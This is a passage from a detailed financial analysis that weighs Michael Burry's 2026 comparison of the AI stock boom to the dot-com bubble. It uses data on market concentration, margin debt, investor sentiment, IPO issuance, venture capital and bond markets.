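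In 1999 investors sold oil companies and insurers because they found them dull, whereas in 2026 they sold software companies because they feared that AI would take those companies' customers. If AI succeeds as its backers hope, some of that selling will prove justified, so Burry's purchase of Adobe depends on the threat being exaggerated. Lululemon, which sells clothes, is closer to the kind of company that investors neglected in 1999.

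The neglected stocks did well at first after March 2000. The equal-weighted S&P 500 returned nearly 10% in 2000 while the ordinary index lost 9%, and Berkshire ended the year more than 70% above its March low. After the crash, Burry bought established companies that others had abandoned, according to Channelchek's *Michael Burry Says This Market Feels Like 1999*. But the equal-weighted index lost 18% in 2002.

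CFA Institute gives returns for the decade from 31 March 2000. It weights the 500 largest US stocks by market value and the stocks in each other group equally.

| Group | Return per year | $10,000 became |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest stocks | −6.6% | $5,000 |
| 500 largest stocks | −1.0% | $9,100 |
| The 490 below the top ten | 2.6% | $12,900 |
| The next 500 by size | 5.4% | $17,000 |

US consumer prices rose about 27% over the same decade, so the 490 barely kept up with inflation. Smaller companies did better, and their owners gained the most from avoiding the largest companies.

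### Concentration and later returns

Research on earlier periods provides little evidence that a concentrated market is about to fall. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024), in *Stock Market Concentration*, found that the S&P 500 returned 23.5% a year from 1994 to 1999, as concentration rose, and 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013, as it fell, compared with an average of 11.4% a year since 1950. Carlson (2026), in *It's a Concentrated World*, uses their work to argue that rising concentration is a normal feature of bull markets.

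That finding doesn't help investors predict what comes next. The largest companies' share of the market rises because their stocks have done well, as Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge, and nobody knows that concentration has peaked until it has been falling for some time. The level of concentration isn't much of a guide either. A study they cite of 47 countries between 1989 and 2011 found that the ten largest stocks averaged 48% of the market, more than in the United States in 2026.

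The dates of past peaks weaken Burry's claim about timing even further. Before 2025, the top-ten share of the whole US market was highest in May 1932, when most of the crash that began in 1929 was over, according to Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak* (2026). The market also stayed top-heavy for a couple of years after March 2000. By late 2020 the share had passed its dot-com level, and an investor who took that as a signal to sell missed several years of exceptional gains.

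There is better evidence that the largest stocks tend to underperform the rest when the market is concentrated. When the top ten held more than 23% of the market's value, the other 490 stocks beat them over the next five years 88% of the time, according to CFA Institute. When the top ten held less than about 19%, the others beat them only 39% of the time. These figures come from Hartford Funds, a fund manager that sells alternatives to index funds. They also rest on few independent cases, because the most concentrated third of the data covers about 18 years, or fewer than four separate five-year periods.

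High valuations probably explain much of the disappointing returns. At the end of 1999, the three largest companies were Microsoft, General Electric and Cisco, which traded at 65, 42 and 97 times forward earnings, respectively. All three lost money for their shareholders over the next 14 years, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. The three largest companies at the end of 2023 traded at 21 to 31 times forward earnings.

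An index can do well in the long run even if its largest companies decline. S&P Global's *In the Shadows of Giants* reports that the ten largest companies of June 1965 made up almost half of the S&P 500, and that three of them later entered bankruptcy proceedings. New companies grew to replace them, and the index did very well over the next 60 years. But the article also describes a "rocky start", and according to CFA Institute, the 500 largest stocks returned only 1.2% a year in the decade to December 1974.

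Poor breadth has been a somewhat better warning sign than concentration, though an imprecise one. Cingari reports that Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs said sharp narrowing had tended to raise the risk of a fall over the next 6 to 12 months, though he still expected profits to push the market higher. Phillips cites the strategist Jim Paulsen, who argues that trouble usually comes when "new era" stocks rise quickly without the rest of the market. After the narrow market of mid-2023, the S&P 500 fell about 10% by late October but was more than 20% higher by the following summer.

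Concentration makes a fall in the leading stocks more damaging to index investors. In the first quarter of 2026, technology was about a third of Morningstar's US market index but caused roughly 70% of its 4.2% decline. In 2000, the Nasdaq Composite lost 39%, but the S&P 500 lost only 9% because many other stocks were rising.

The rest of the S&P 500 was less able to offset a fall in its largest companies in May 2026 than in March 2000. If the ten largest companies had lost half their value in March 2000 and the other stocks had not moved, the index would have fallen 13%. The other stocks would have had to rise 18% to make up the loss. In May 2026, the same losses would have cut the index by 20%, and the other stocks would have had to rise 34%.

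## Retail enthusiasm

Burry's fifth premise was that the public had become eager to buy shares. In spring 2026 individual investors were borrowing and trading heavily, but surveys found much less optimism than in early 2000, and US consumers were gloomier than at any time on record. This difference in mood weakens Burry's comparison less than it seems to, because professional investors did most of the buying in the dot-com bubble.

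Retail investors invest their own money, while institutions such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds invest money for others. Retail enthusiasm can mean what retail investors say in surveys, how much of their wealth they hold in shares, or how much they risk through borrowing and options.

These measures can diverge because they weight people differently. A survey counts everyone equally, while total share ownership depends mostly on the rich, and total borrowing on a small group of active traders. Holdings can also grow without anyone buying. If a household has $40,000 in shares and $60,000 in the bank, and share prices rise by half, shares go from 40% to 50% of its wealth, even if it has grown nervous about the market and bought nothing.

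### What investors expected

Every week the American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) asks its members where they think share prices will go over the next six months. On 6 January 2000, a record 75% expected a rise, according to investingLive's *US stock market sentiment is getting a tad frothy* (2025). On 7 May 2026, the day before Burry's post, 38.3% expected a rise (Pluang's *Bullish sentiment rises to 38.3% as pessimism among investors declines* (2026)). That is close to the long-term average of 37.6% (YCharts' *US Investor Sentiment, % Bullish*). About 33% expected a fall, and this rose to 36.6% a week later (Pluang's *Bullish sentiment rises to 39.3% while neutral sentiment falls* (2026)).

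AAII members care enough about investing to join an association for it, so a mania should show up among them early. Retail investors had some doubts even about the most popular shares. On 6 May, Malik reported that sentiment about Intel on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, was "bearish", although the shares had almost tripled since January.

The AAII survey is no use for timing the market, however. LeCompte's *AAII Investor Sentiment as a Stock Market Indicator* found a correlation of only −0.11 between members' optimism and the S&P 500's return over the following 26 weeks. The data run from 1987 to 2025, and in the more recent half the correlation was close to zero. The record reading came in January 2000, at the start of the Nasdaq Composite's final surge and nine weeks before its peak.

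### What households owned

Shares made up about 45% of Americans' financial assets in mid-2025, including shares held through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's household accounts. That was a record, and higher than at the dot-com peak. The S&P 500 rose by about a fifth between then and 8 May 2026, so the proportion had probably risen further by the time of Burry's post.

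Much of the increase came from rising prices. Ownership has spread more slowly. In the Fed's survey of family finances, 52% of families owned some shares in 2001 and 58% in 2022. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares by value, so the total can be at a record while most people have little at stake.

### Borrowing to buy shares

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from their brokers against the shares in their accounts. An investor who has $10,000 and borrows another $10,000 can buy $20,000 of shares. A 25% rise or fall in the shares then becomes a 50% gain or loss on the investor's own money, before interest. After such a fall, the broker may demand more cash or sell the shares, and these forced sales can turn a modest fall in the market into a steep one.

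The 2000 figures below come from New York Stock Exchange records. The 2026 total comes from FINRA's *Margin Statistics* and the GDP ratio from the data firm Convex Trade. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, counts more firms than the exchange did, so the table slightly overstates the growth.

| | March 2000 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin debt | $279 billion | $1,304 billion |
| Margin debt as a share of GDP | About 2.8% | About 4% |
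| Change over the previous six months | +55% | +10% |

Relative to share prices, investors were borrowing about as much in spring 2026 as at the dot-com peak. In April 2026 margin debt was 4.7 times its March 2000 level, and in early May the S&P 500 was 4.9 times its March 2000 level. Margin debt was larger relative to the economy than in 2000, but so was the stock market.

The growth in margin debt looks more alarming when measured from 1997. Advisor Perspectives calculates that margin debt grew 561% after inflation between then and October 2026, while the S&P 500 grew 355%.

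The difference in how fast borrowing grew was clearer when Burry wrote. Borrowing surged in the last months of the dot-com bubble, but in the six months to April 2026 it grew no faster than might be expected in a rising market. It then accelerated, and by the end of June, a few weeks after Burry's post, margin debt had reached $1,502 billion. That was up 23% in three months, close to the 22% rise in the three months to March 2000.

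According to Advisor Perspectives, margin debt peaked in the same month as the Nasdaq Composite in 2000, three months before the S&P 500 in 2007, and two months before the S&P 500 in 2021. But the figures come out weeks late, and a peak is visible only after borrowing has fallen for a while. Margin debt fell between January and March 2026, just before the spring rally began. Advisor Perspectives considers the past episodes too few for margin debt to be a reliable warning.

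Charles Schwab (2026), one of the largest US brokers, reported a record $136 billion of margin loans at the end of April. More than a fifth of that money financed long/short strategies, which bet on some shares and against others rather than on a rising market.

### Day traders, options and leveraged funds

Online trading was new in the late 1990s. About 5 million of the roughly 80 million Americans who owned shares used internet brokers in early 2000, according to an official report summarised by the legal publisher Mondaq (2000). The online broker E-Trade was handling about 283,000 transactions a day, more than twice as many as Merrill Lynch, which had 20,200 consultants and other investment professionals (Barber and Odean, *The Internet and the Investor*).

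In February 2000, the congressional watchdog GAO counted about 7,000 day traders, who buy and sell the same shares within a day. They were less than 0.1% of the individuals who traded securities, but industry officials estimated that they accounted for 10% to 15% of Nasdaq volume. Regulators responded with rules that included a $25,000 minimum balance for frequent day traders. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved ending that minimum on 14 April 2026, according to FINRA (2026).

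Schwab's customers made a record 10.3 million trades a day in April 2026, about 36 times E-Trade's daily total in 2000. But most online trades no longer carry a commission, so people trade more readily and in smaller amounts. Although existing customers were trading more, Schwab opened 437,000 new brokerage accounts that month, the same number as a year earlier.

*Fortune* (2025) reported that individuals accounted for about 20% of US trading volume in early 2025. That share is weak evidence for or against a bubble. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by Griffin, Harris and colleagues, examined Nasdaq's clearing records for 1997 to 2002 and found that the split of technology trading between individuals and institutions barely changed, even as prices soared and then collapsed.

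The biggest change since 2000 is what retail investors can buy. In 2000, most options expired once a month. Since 2022, traders have been able to buy S&P 500 options that expire on any trading day, and by 2025 more than half of all trading in S&P 500 options was in those expiring the same day. If the index stands at 100, an option to buy at 101 by the close might cost 20 cents. The option pays $1, five times its cost, if the index ends the day at 102, but the buyer loses the whole 20 cents if it ends at 101 or below.

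Leveraged funds, which were a small business in 2000, are designed to return a multiple of an index's daily move. A fund with $100 million of clients' money and a target of twice the daily return holds $200 million of exposure. If the index rises 10%, the clients' money grows to $120 million and the exposure to $220 million. The fund then needs $240 million of exposure to double the next day's move, so it has to buy another $20 million. After a fall, it has to sell. This trading adds to the market's move that day, so a rise in prices can mechanically cause a further rise.

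Buying an option or a leveraged fund requires no loan from a broker, so the risk doesn't appear in margin debt. A comparison based on margin debt alone probably understates how much risk retail investors were taking in 2026. It is hard to say by how much, because professionals use the same products.

### The radio and the "boy wonders"

Burry told anecdotes about AI talk on the radio, fear of missing out in chip stocks, and several "boy wonders" who had made fortunes with options and borrowed money. The boy wonders reminded him of the overnight fortunes of the late 1990s, according to *‘Big Short’ Michael Burry*.

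A researcher could test the remark about the radio by using transcripts to count how often broadcasters mentioned AI in May 2026 and the internet in early 2000. The count would need to include general stations, because business channels always talk about whatever is moving the market. Surveys provide a rough check on what the public was thinking about. In July 2026 about 13% of consumers brought up AI unprompted in interviews with the University of Michigan, compared with virtually none a year earlier (University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (2026)). That is a large increase, but in May 57% had complained unprompted about high prices.

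Stories of young traders who made fortunes are weaker evidence of a mania because the losers get little attention. If 100,000 traders each bet everything on ten coin tosses in a row, doubling their money with every win, about 98 would turn $1,000 into just over $1 million, with no skill and in any kind of market. The rest would lose everything. To learn whether there was a mania, a researcher would need brokers' records of how many people opened options accounts, how much they bet and how the whole group did.

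In *Online Investors* (2002), Barber and Odean followed 1,607 people who switched from telephone to online trading in the 1990s. Before the switch, they had beaten the market by more than 2% a year. Afterwards, they traded more often and more speculatively, and lagged the market by more than 3% a year. Barber and Odean attribute the change mainly to overconfidence, which early success tends to increase.

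### Consumer sentiment at opposite extremes

The University of Michigan's consumer survey asks households about their finances and the economy. Its index averaged 110.1 in the first quarter of 2000, the highest of any quarter since 1960 (*The Index of Consumer Sentiment*). The index's expectations component reached 108.6 in January 2000, the highest of any month since 1952 (*Components of the Index of Consumer Sentiment*).

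In May 2026 the index was 44.8, the lowest ever, according to *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* by the survey's director, Hsu (2026). The preliminary reading of 48.2, published on the morning of Burry's post, was already a record low (Torres, 2026, *Payroll Beat Sends Stocks to Fresh Records for The Fourth Consecutive Session*). Hsu blamed the cost of living and petrol prices, which the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up. Sentiment fell especially steeply among people with low incomes or no degree, according to FloorDaily's *Consumer Sentiment Declined 10% to 44.8 in May* (2026).

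Some of the gap may come from the survey itself, which moved from telephone to web interviews in 2024. Hsu argues that the record low is real. The previous low, in June 2022, was 50.0 by telephone and 46.3 in a parallel web trial, and the May 2026 reading was below both. But the Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) compares the index with five other measures of consumers' mood and estimates that recent readings are 25 to 30 points too low.

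Adding 25 to 30 points would raise the May figure to between 70 and 75, which would no longer be a record low but would still be at least 35 points below early 2000. The Conference Board's confidence index was also weak in May 2026, at 93.1, whereas it had regularly reached 130 before the pandemic (AP's *Even as stock market hits highs, most Americans are cutting back* (2026)). Politics doesn't explain the gap either, since even Republicans, whose party held the White House, scored only 84.6 in Michigan's May survey.

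So the public mood of early 2000 was missing in 2026. But the index mostly measures how people feel about household budgets and business conditions. Americans had good reasons to be cheerful in early 2000 apart from the stock market, with unemployment near 4% and incomes rising. And people can feel poor and still expect shares to rise. In February 2026, when the index was at 56.6, consumers broadly expected the stock market to keep rising, according to the University of Michigan's *Sentiment stagnates, wealth gaps grow* (2026).

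In the same release, sentiment among the wealthiest consumers was more than 30% higher than among people without shares. The top fifth of earners accounted for nearly 60% of consumer spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Moody's figures in CFO Dive. Oxford Economics estimates that each extra dollar of stock wealth now adds five cents to spending, up from less than two cents in 2010, as Fortune (2025) reported. A boom can therefore support the profits of companies that sell to the rich while most households feel no benefit.

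### Who bought in 1999–2000

A gloomy public would be strong evidence against the dot-com analogy if the public had driven the dot-com bubble. Newspapers at the time commonly said that it had. Griffin and colleagues tested this on about 500 software and computer-services companies listed on Nasdaq, by separating deliberate purchases from gains in price:

net active buying = holdings at the end of a quarter − what the opening holdings would be worth after price changes alone − shares that mutual funds bought with clients' new money

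If institutions start a quarter with $100 million of technology shares, prices rise 30% and the institutions end with $150 million, their old holdings account for $130 million and new purchases for $20 million. If clients' new money paid for $5 million of those purchases, the study credits that $5 million to individuals and treats the other $15 million as the institutions' own choice.

| Share of technology purchases | January 1997 to March 2000 | April 2000 to March 2001 |
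|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |

Institutions made most of the purchases of technology shares as prices rose, and individuals became the main buyers during the collapse. Institutions were choosing technology, not only buying it through funds that must hold it. Institutions other than technology-oriented mutual funds and hedge funds made 56.3% of technology purchases, but only 31% of purchases of other shares over the same period.

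Some institutions must have known that prices were too high. Griffin and colleagues looked at six companies that had sold part of a subsidiary to the public, after which the parent's remaining stake was worth more than the whole parent. Anyone could work out that the subsidiary's shares were overpriced, yet institutions kept buying them until 12 trading days before the prices corrected. Brunnermeier and Nagel's *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) found that hedge funds also invested heavily in technology and avoided much of the crash by selling individual stocks before they fell.

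The case for blaming the public is stronger for smaller companies. Griffin and colleagues found that individuals were entirely responsible for driving up the prices of the smallest technology stocks. An article from NYU's Stern business school attributes the internet bubble largely to large numbers of optimistic individuals, and reports that internet shares made up 20% of trading volume in February 2000, more than three times their share of the market's value. Griffin's main measure also excludes each new company until the quarter after its listing, so it misses any rush by individuals to buy in the first weeks, when new shares often soared.

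Clients can also influence what professionals buy. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009), Greenwood and Nagel found that younger fund managers bet more heavily on technology than older ones, and that investors put large sums into the younger managers' funds before the 2000 peak.

On balance, the record-low sentiment of May 2026 weakens Burry's claim of a public mania but not his broader claim of a bubble. A market driven by wealthy households and institutions is closer to what Griffin and colleagues found than to the popular memory of 1999. Professional investors were enthusiastic in May 2026. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, those holding more shares than usual outnumbered those holding fewer by 50 percentage points, up from 13 in April. That was the largest monthly jump in the survey's records, which begin in 2001 (Williams (2026), in *May 2026*).

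Neither institutional nor retail trading would have shown in advance when the market would peak. Institutions had been buying technology stocks for more than three years when their net purchases peaked on 7 March 2000. They then sold through the end of April, while customers of discount brokers bought more. Griffin and colleagues could identify this shift only years later, from confidential trading records.

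## Share sales, venture capital and corporate debt

Burry's sixth premise was that money had become too easy to raise. In 2026 AI companies took a larger share of venture capital, and probably of highly rated corporate bonds, than the whole technology, media and telecoms sector did around 2000. But companies were not yet selling new shares in the huge volumes seen in the last months of the dot-com bubble. Sales on that scale began with SpaceX's record stock market listing on 12 June 2026, less than four weeks after Burry's post about AI financing.

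### Why new shares matter

A company can sell new shares in an initial public offering (IPO), when it first lists on a stock exchange, or in later offerings. Investors pay for these shares with new savings or by selling other assets, so a large enough supply of new shares can push down prices across the market.

Share sales also hint at what insiders think. Founders and executives know their company better than outsiders do, and they gain most by selling when the price is above what they think the company is worth. Newly listed shares have been poor investments on average. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) found that 1,479 companies that listed in the United States between 2012 and 2021 returned 21.6 percentage points less than the market over the three years after their first day of trading. They trailed older companies of similar size and valuation by 12.3 points, so part of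 the gap with the market reflects the kind of company that lists.

For the market as a whole, the usual measure is net issuance over twelve months:

net issuance = (new shares sold − shares bought back) ÷ total value of the stock market

More share issuance was one of the features that set the crashes apart in Greenwood, Shleifer and You's study.

### The end of selling restrictions in 2000

When a company lists, its founders, employees and early backers usually sign a lockup, an agreement not to sell their shares for about six months. By Ritter's figures, the companies that listed in 1999 were worth $652 billion at the end of their first trading days. The shares they sold to the public made up about $102 billion of that, or 16%. Insiders and early backers held the other $550 billion, most of it presumably under lockup.

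Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sells 16 million of them to the public. A few enthusiasts can keep the price at $100 even if everyone else thinks the shares are worth $30. The doubters can't easily bet against the company, because few shares are available to borrow. Six months later, insiders can sell the other 84 million. If they sell even a quarter of those, the number of shares in public hands more than doubles, and the price has to fall until less enthusiastic investors will buy them.

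Ofek and Richardson used this mechanism to explain why the internet bubble burst when it did. Insiders at a company that listed in October 1999 could typically start selling their shares in April 2000. So many companies had listed that the volume of expiring lockups was unprecedented, and insiders sold heavily. After lockups expired, internet stocks had long-run returns as much as 33% below normal.

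*Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* disputes this account. It shows that when internet stocks fell 58% in five weeks of March and April 2000, losing almost $700 billion of value, they fell whether or not their lockups had expired. Their daily returns barely depended on how many shares came out of lockup that day, or on how many new ones companies sold. The added supply of shares therefore probably didn't cause the crash. Insider selling could still have contributed by persuading investors that internet shares in general were overpriced, which would have made them all fall together.

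### New listings then and now

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed | 476 | 380 | 90 | About 60 |
| Money raised | $65 billion | $65 billion | $39 billion | About $115 billion |
| Average first-day gain | 71% | 56% | 29% | 19% (SpaceX only) |
| Share making a loss | 76% | 81% | 53% | Not available |

The figures up to 2025 are Ritter's. The 2026 figures add SpaceX to a count by the newsletter publisher Altimetry, which found that about 60 "prominent" listings had raised nearly $40 billion before SpaceX's. Ritter's definition may be stricter than Altimetry's.

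The first-day gain is the rise from a company's offer price to its closing price on the first day of trading. A high average means buyers were eager enough that companies could have charged far more for their shares. Between October 1999 and March 2000, 93 newly listed companies doubled in price on their first day, by Ritter's count, compared with five in all of 2025.

Investors in 1999 seemed to prefer companies without profits. Loss-making companies gained 81% on their first day of trading, compared with 40% for profitable ones. In 2025 the gains were 40% and 17%. The proportion of loss-makers among new listings is a weaker sign of a bubble, because biotech companies usually list years before they have a product to sell. Loss-makers made up 81% of new listings in 2018, when there was little talk of a mania.

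SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with his AI company xAI, and investors expected two more giant AI listings to follow (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). SpaceX sold about 556 million shares at $135 each (Space Daily, 2026, *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut*). The shares rose 19% on 12 June, their first day of trading (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*). That is the average first-day gain for US listings since 1980, but the sale was so large that the first buyers made about $14 billion in a day, more than the first buyers in all 90 listings of 2025 combined.

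Whether this was a wave of new listings depends on the measure. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, prefers to compare the full value of newly listed companies with the value of the whole market. By that measure, he writes in *Waiting for the IPO wave*, new listings were 5% of the market in 1999, 3% in 2021 and 1% in 2025. SpaceX alone, at about $2.2 trillion, was roughly 3%.

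The 2026 listings look much smaller when measured by how much money buyers had to provide. Companies that listed in 1999 raised about 0.5% of the market's value. In late May 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that listings would raise a record $225 billion that year, or about 0.35% of the market's value. SpaceX raised little for its size because it sold only about 4% of the company. Funds that track the S&P 500 didn't have to buy SpaceX shares immediately because S&P Global had declined to relax the index's entry rules (Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026)).

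SpaceX sold only a small part of itself in its listing, so its lockup covered far more shares than the listing did. Those shares became available for sale in stages, including 911 million on 6 August, and the rest were to follow by mid-2027. Altimetry reports that Goldman expected a bigger increase in the supply of shares in 2027, as the lockups from 2026 expired. None of this selling could have affected the market in May.

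### Lamont's issuance test

Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: prices that are too high, investors who think so but expect further gains, an influx of new investors, and heavy share issuance. He gives extra weight to prices and issuance because they are easier to measure. In late 2025 he found the other three signs but not issuance. Net issuance was more than 5% of the market's value at the peak in 2000 but −0.9% in November 2025, meaning companies were buying back more shares than they sold (Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*). If AI shares were wildly overpriced, it was odd that companies planning to spend trillions of dollars weren't selling any.

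In an interview with Fortune (2026) early in the year, Lamont added, "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet." He suggested watching for SpaceX to go public and for others to do the same.

By the week of SpaceX's listing, Lamont was much more worried, mainly because of chip stocks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reports Lamont's measure of dispersion, which is how widely monthly returns differ among individual stocks worldwide. April and May 2026 had the third- and fourth-highest readings since 1995, behind only December 1999 and February 2000, which both fall within the period Burry had in mind. Lamont still declined to call it a bubble, since AI might really have changed what the companies were worth.

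In November he changed his mind. He put the chance that the US market was in an AI bubble at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in twelve months, or 3.1% of the market's value.

SpaceX inflates that total because Lamont's method counts the company at its full market value, even though investors bought only a small fraction of it. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. The seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, sold a net $276 billion of stock. Without those seven and SpaceX, US companies bought back about $84 billion more stock than they sold.

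The 3.1% also can't be compared directly with the −0.9% of a year earlier. Lamont's November post for Acadian Asset Management, *The smart money is selling equity*, says 3.1% is lower than the 2021 peak, but his earlier essay put that peak at just over 2%. He appears to have changed the calculation between the two.

Lamont named further events that would make him certain, including a successful listing by the AI company Anthropic and a wave of smaller listings, perhaps five a week. Anthropic's shares closed 17% higher on their first day, 19 November (The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026)). There were fewer than three smaller listings a week in the first half of the year.

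Other investors are less worried by heavy issuance. One view quoted in *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) is that companies tend to sell shares when profits are growing and buyers are plentiful, and that those conditions can last. Lamont wasn't sure whether companies were selling because their shares were overpriced or because they needed money for data centres. The investment firm GMO, however, warned that the extra supply could help cause a 20% fall, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026).

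The issuance test counts against Burry on timing. Share sales were close to their height in early 2000, whereas the big sales of the AI boom hadn't started in May 2026. Even a landmark listing can come years before the market peaks. The browser company Netscape listed in August 1995, more than four years before the Nasdaq Composite's peak.

### Burry's venture capital and bond figures

Burry took his figures for 2026 from a note that Slok published on 18 May, and added the figures for the dot-com years. Slok wrote that AI had gone from an equity story to "a capital markets-wide transformation", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Says Today's AI Debt Bubble Mirrors The Dot-Com Era* (2026). Slok's *The impact of AI on the economy and financial markets* (2026) also charts the percentages, using data from Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Bloomberg and Crunchbase. His *AI and Financial Stability*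 (2026), a paper he presented at a European Central Bank forum in June, gives the dollar amounts.

Investment-grade bonds come from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. High-yield bonds, or junk bonds, come from riskier companies and pay more interest.

| | Technology, media and telecoms, 1999–2000 | AI, 2026 to mid-May | AI, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | About 80% (1999) | 87% | $220 billion of $253 billion |
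| Investment-grade bonds | 25–30% (2000) | 49% | $140 billion of $286 billion |
| Junk bonds | 40–50% (2000) | 38% | $21 billion of $55 billion |

AI's 87% share of venture capital is better compared with the roughly 80% that went to technology companies as a whole in 1999. Many headlines instead use the "less than 40%" that went to internet companies, which is unfair because "AI" in 2026 covered chip designers, robot makers and a great deal of ordinary software, while "internet" in 1999 was only one part of technology. Burry gave both 1999 figures in the same post. Using the broader one reduces the gap from at least 47 percentage points to about seven.

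A strict comparison would use the same broad sector, technology, in both years. In 2026 that sector would include almost all AI companies and some of the companies that received the other $33 billion. If half of that money went to technology companies without an AI product, the sector's share was about 93%, compared with 80% in 1999. On that assumption, venture capital was somewhat more concentrated than in the dot-com bubble, but far less than twice as concentrated. The 2026 total also covers less than five months, so a few very large investments can dominate it.

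The bond figures need a different correction because Slok subtracts repayments of old bonds, which raises the share of companies that have only recently started to borrow. If AI companies sold $150 billion of bonds and repaid $10 billion, while other companies sold $450 billion and repaid $304 billion, AI's share would be 49% after repayments but 25% before. Burry didn't say whether his figures for 2000 subtract repayments. If they don't, AI's lead in investment-grade bonds may be much smaller than it appears.

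Burry's junk-bond figures suggest that AI debt was "cleaner" than dot-com debt, although he used them to argue that it was not. In 2000 the technology, media and telecoms sector's share of junk bonds was 1.3 to 2 times its share of investment-grade bonds, so it relied unusually heavily on risky borrowing. In 2026 AI's share of junk bonds was lower than its share of investment-grade bonds. Junk made up 13% of AI companies' bonds, compared with 19% of other issuers' bonds.

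Jain's better argument is that credit ratings can be wrong. He says more than $100 billion of the investment-grade bonds that technology, media and telecoms companies issued in 1999 and 2000 had become junk by 2002. A good rating in May 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how AI debt would fare if demand for AI collapsed.

### Private losses and the hyperscalers' cash

The venture capital figures fit Burry's claim that the biggest loss-makers were still private. Private AI companies raised $220 billion in less than five months, more than three times what all new listings raised in 1999. It is still well over the 1999 figure after inflation, which has roughly doubled consumer prices since. (Money raised isn't the same as money lost, of course, since companies can save it or buy equipment with it.)

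Who bears the losses affects how a bubble ends. When a listed company disappoints investors, its shares can fall within minutes and drag down an index. Shares in private companies rarely trade, and venture funds can take months to write down an investment that has lost value. Losses at private companies reach the stock market mainly when those companies stop buying chips and computing power from listed companies, or when they go public.

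The usual reply to Burry is that hyperscalers were doing much of the building and paying for it from their own profits. Apollo's *How AI-Related Funding Will Reshape Credit Markets* assumed, in a chart using data from December 2025, that they would cover 20% of their capital spending with investment-grade bonds. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected five of them to spend $677 billion in 2026, and 20% of that is $135 billion. AI-linked companies had already issued $140 billion in bonds by mid-May. Some of those companies weren't hyperscalers, but 20% still looks too low.

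Even so, the reply was largely right in May. At an even pace, the five companies would have spent about $250 billion by mid-May. Even if they had issued all those AI-linked bonds themselves and spent all the proceeds on building, almost half the money would still have had to come from elsewhere. Most of the rest probably came from profits, though some came from private loans and leases.

Slok argues that the rest of the financing was also safer than in the 1990s. He says technology companies then depended on share sales and short-term bank loans, while in 2026 pension funds and insurers were making loans that lasted decades and had no need to pull out in a panic. He overstates the contrast, since by Burry's figures the dot-com era's technology and telecoms companies also sold a great many bonds. Long loans also suit data centre buildings better than the chips inside them, which wear out or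 become obsolete much sooner. Apollo also has a financial interest in this argument, because it invests in private debt. In August, *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (Slok, 2026) estimated that AI companies could support more than $2 trillion of further investment-grade debt and that public bond markets might absorb less than half of it by 2030.

By the autumn the hyperscalers needed more outside money. Lichtenberg reports that Alphabet and Meta, which had been buying back shares, were now selling them, and that Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion to pay for AI. In 2000 telecommunications companies had to stop building when investors would no longer fund them. In May 2026 the hyperscalers could have kept building from their profits, but by November at least some of them would have had to cut back if investors had similarly lost confidence.

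## The claim that stocks ignored jobs reports

Burry's seventh premise was that stocks "are not up or down because of jobs or consumer sentiment". Moneywise takes him to mean that investors were ignoring economic data and world events and thinking only about AI. His sentence can mean any of the following:

- Share prices don't move when economic data come out.
- Prices do move, but other news, in this case about AI, moves them more.
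- The level of share prices no longer matches the state of the economy.

Jobs reports did move markets in 2026. News about AI often moved AI stocks more, as Burry said, but economic data seldom explain most share price movements. Investors also responded to economic data in the last months of the dot-com bubble.

### Measuring the response to a jobs report

The US Labor Department publishes its jobs report monthly, normally on a Friday, an hour before the New York stock market opens. The headline figure is the change in the number of people on employers' payrolls since the previous month. Economists publish forecasts in advance, and investors trade on them. If everyone expects 100,000 new jobs and the report shows 100,000, investors learn little and have no reason to change what they will pay for stocks.

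Researchers therefore compare prices with the surprise, which is the published figure minus the forecast. In an event study they collect many releases and estimate this equation:

return = a + b × surprise + error

The return is the percentage change in a stock index around the release. The constant a is the average return when the data match the forecast, and b is the response to each unit of surprise, which is zero if investors ignore the data. The error covers everything else that moved prices. If b is 0.5 for every 100,000 jobs, a report that beats forecasts by 200,000 adds 1% to the index.

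The effect of a jobs report on stocks is hard to measure, mostly because other news also moves prices. A full day's return reflects company results, wars and speeches, so careful studies use the change in stock futures, which are contracts on an index that trade before the market opens, over the few minutes around the release. The headline surprise also omits news in the report itself, such as the unemployment rate, wages and corrections to earlier months.

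A cruder test compares the size of price moves, up or down, on release days and ordinary days. It needs no forecasts, but it can miss a real response. Savor and Wilson (2013), in *How Much Do Investors Care About Macroeconomic Risk?*, studied US stocks from 1958 to 2009 and found that daily swings were only slightly larger on days with major scheduled announcements. But average returns were much higher on those days, beating safe Treasury bills by about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% on other days. Investors apparently earned a reward for holding shares through the announcements, which makes little sense if the announcements didn't matter to them.

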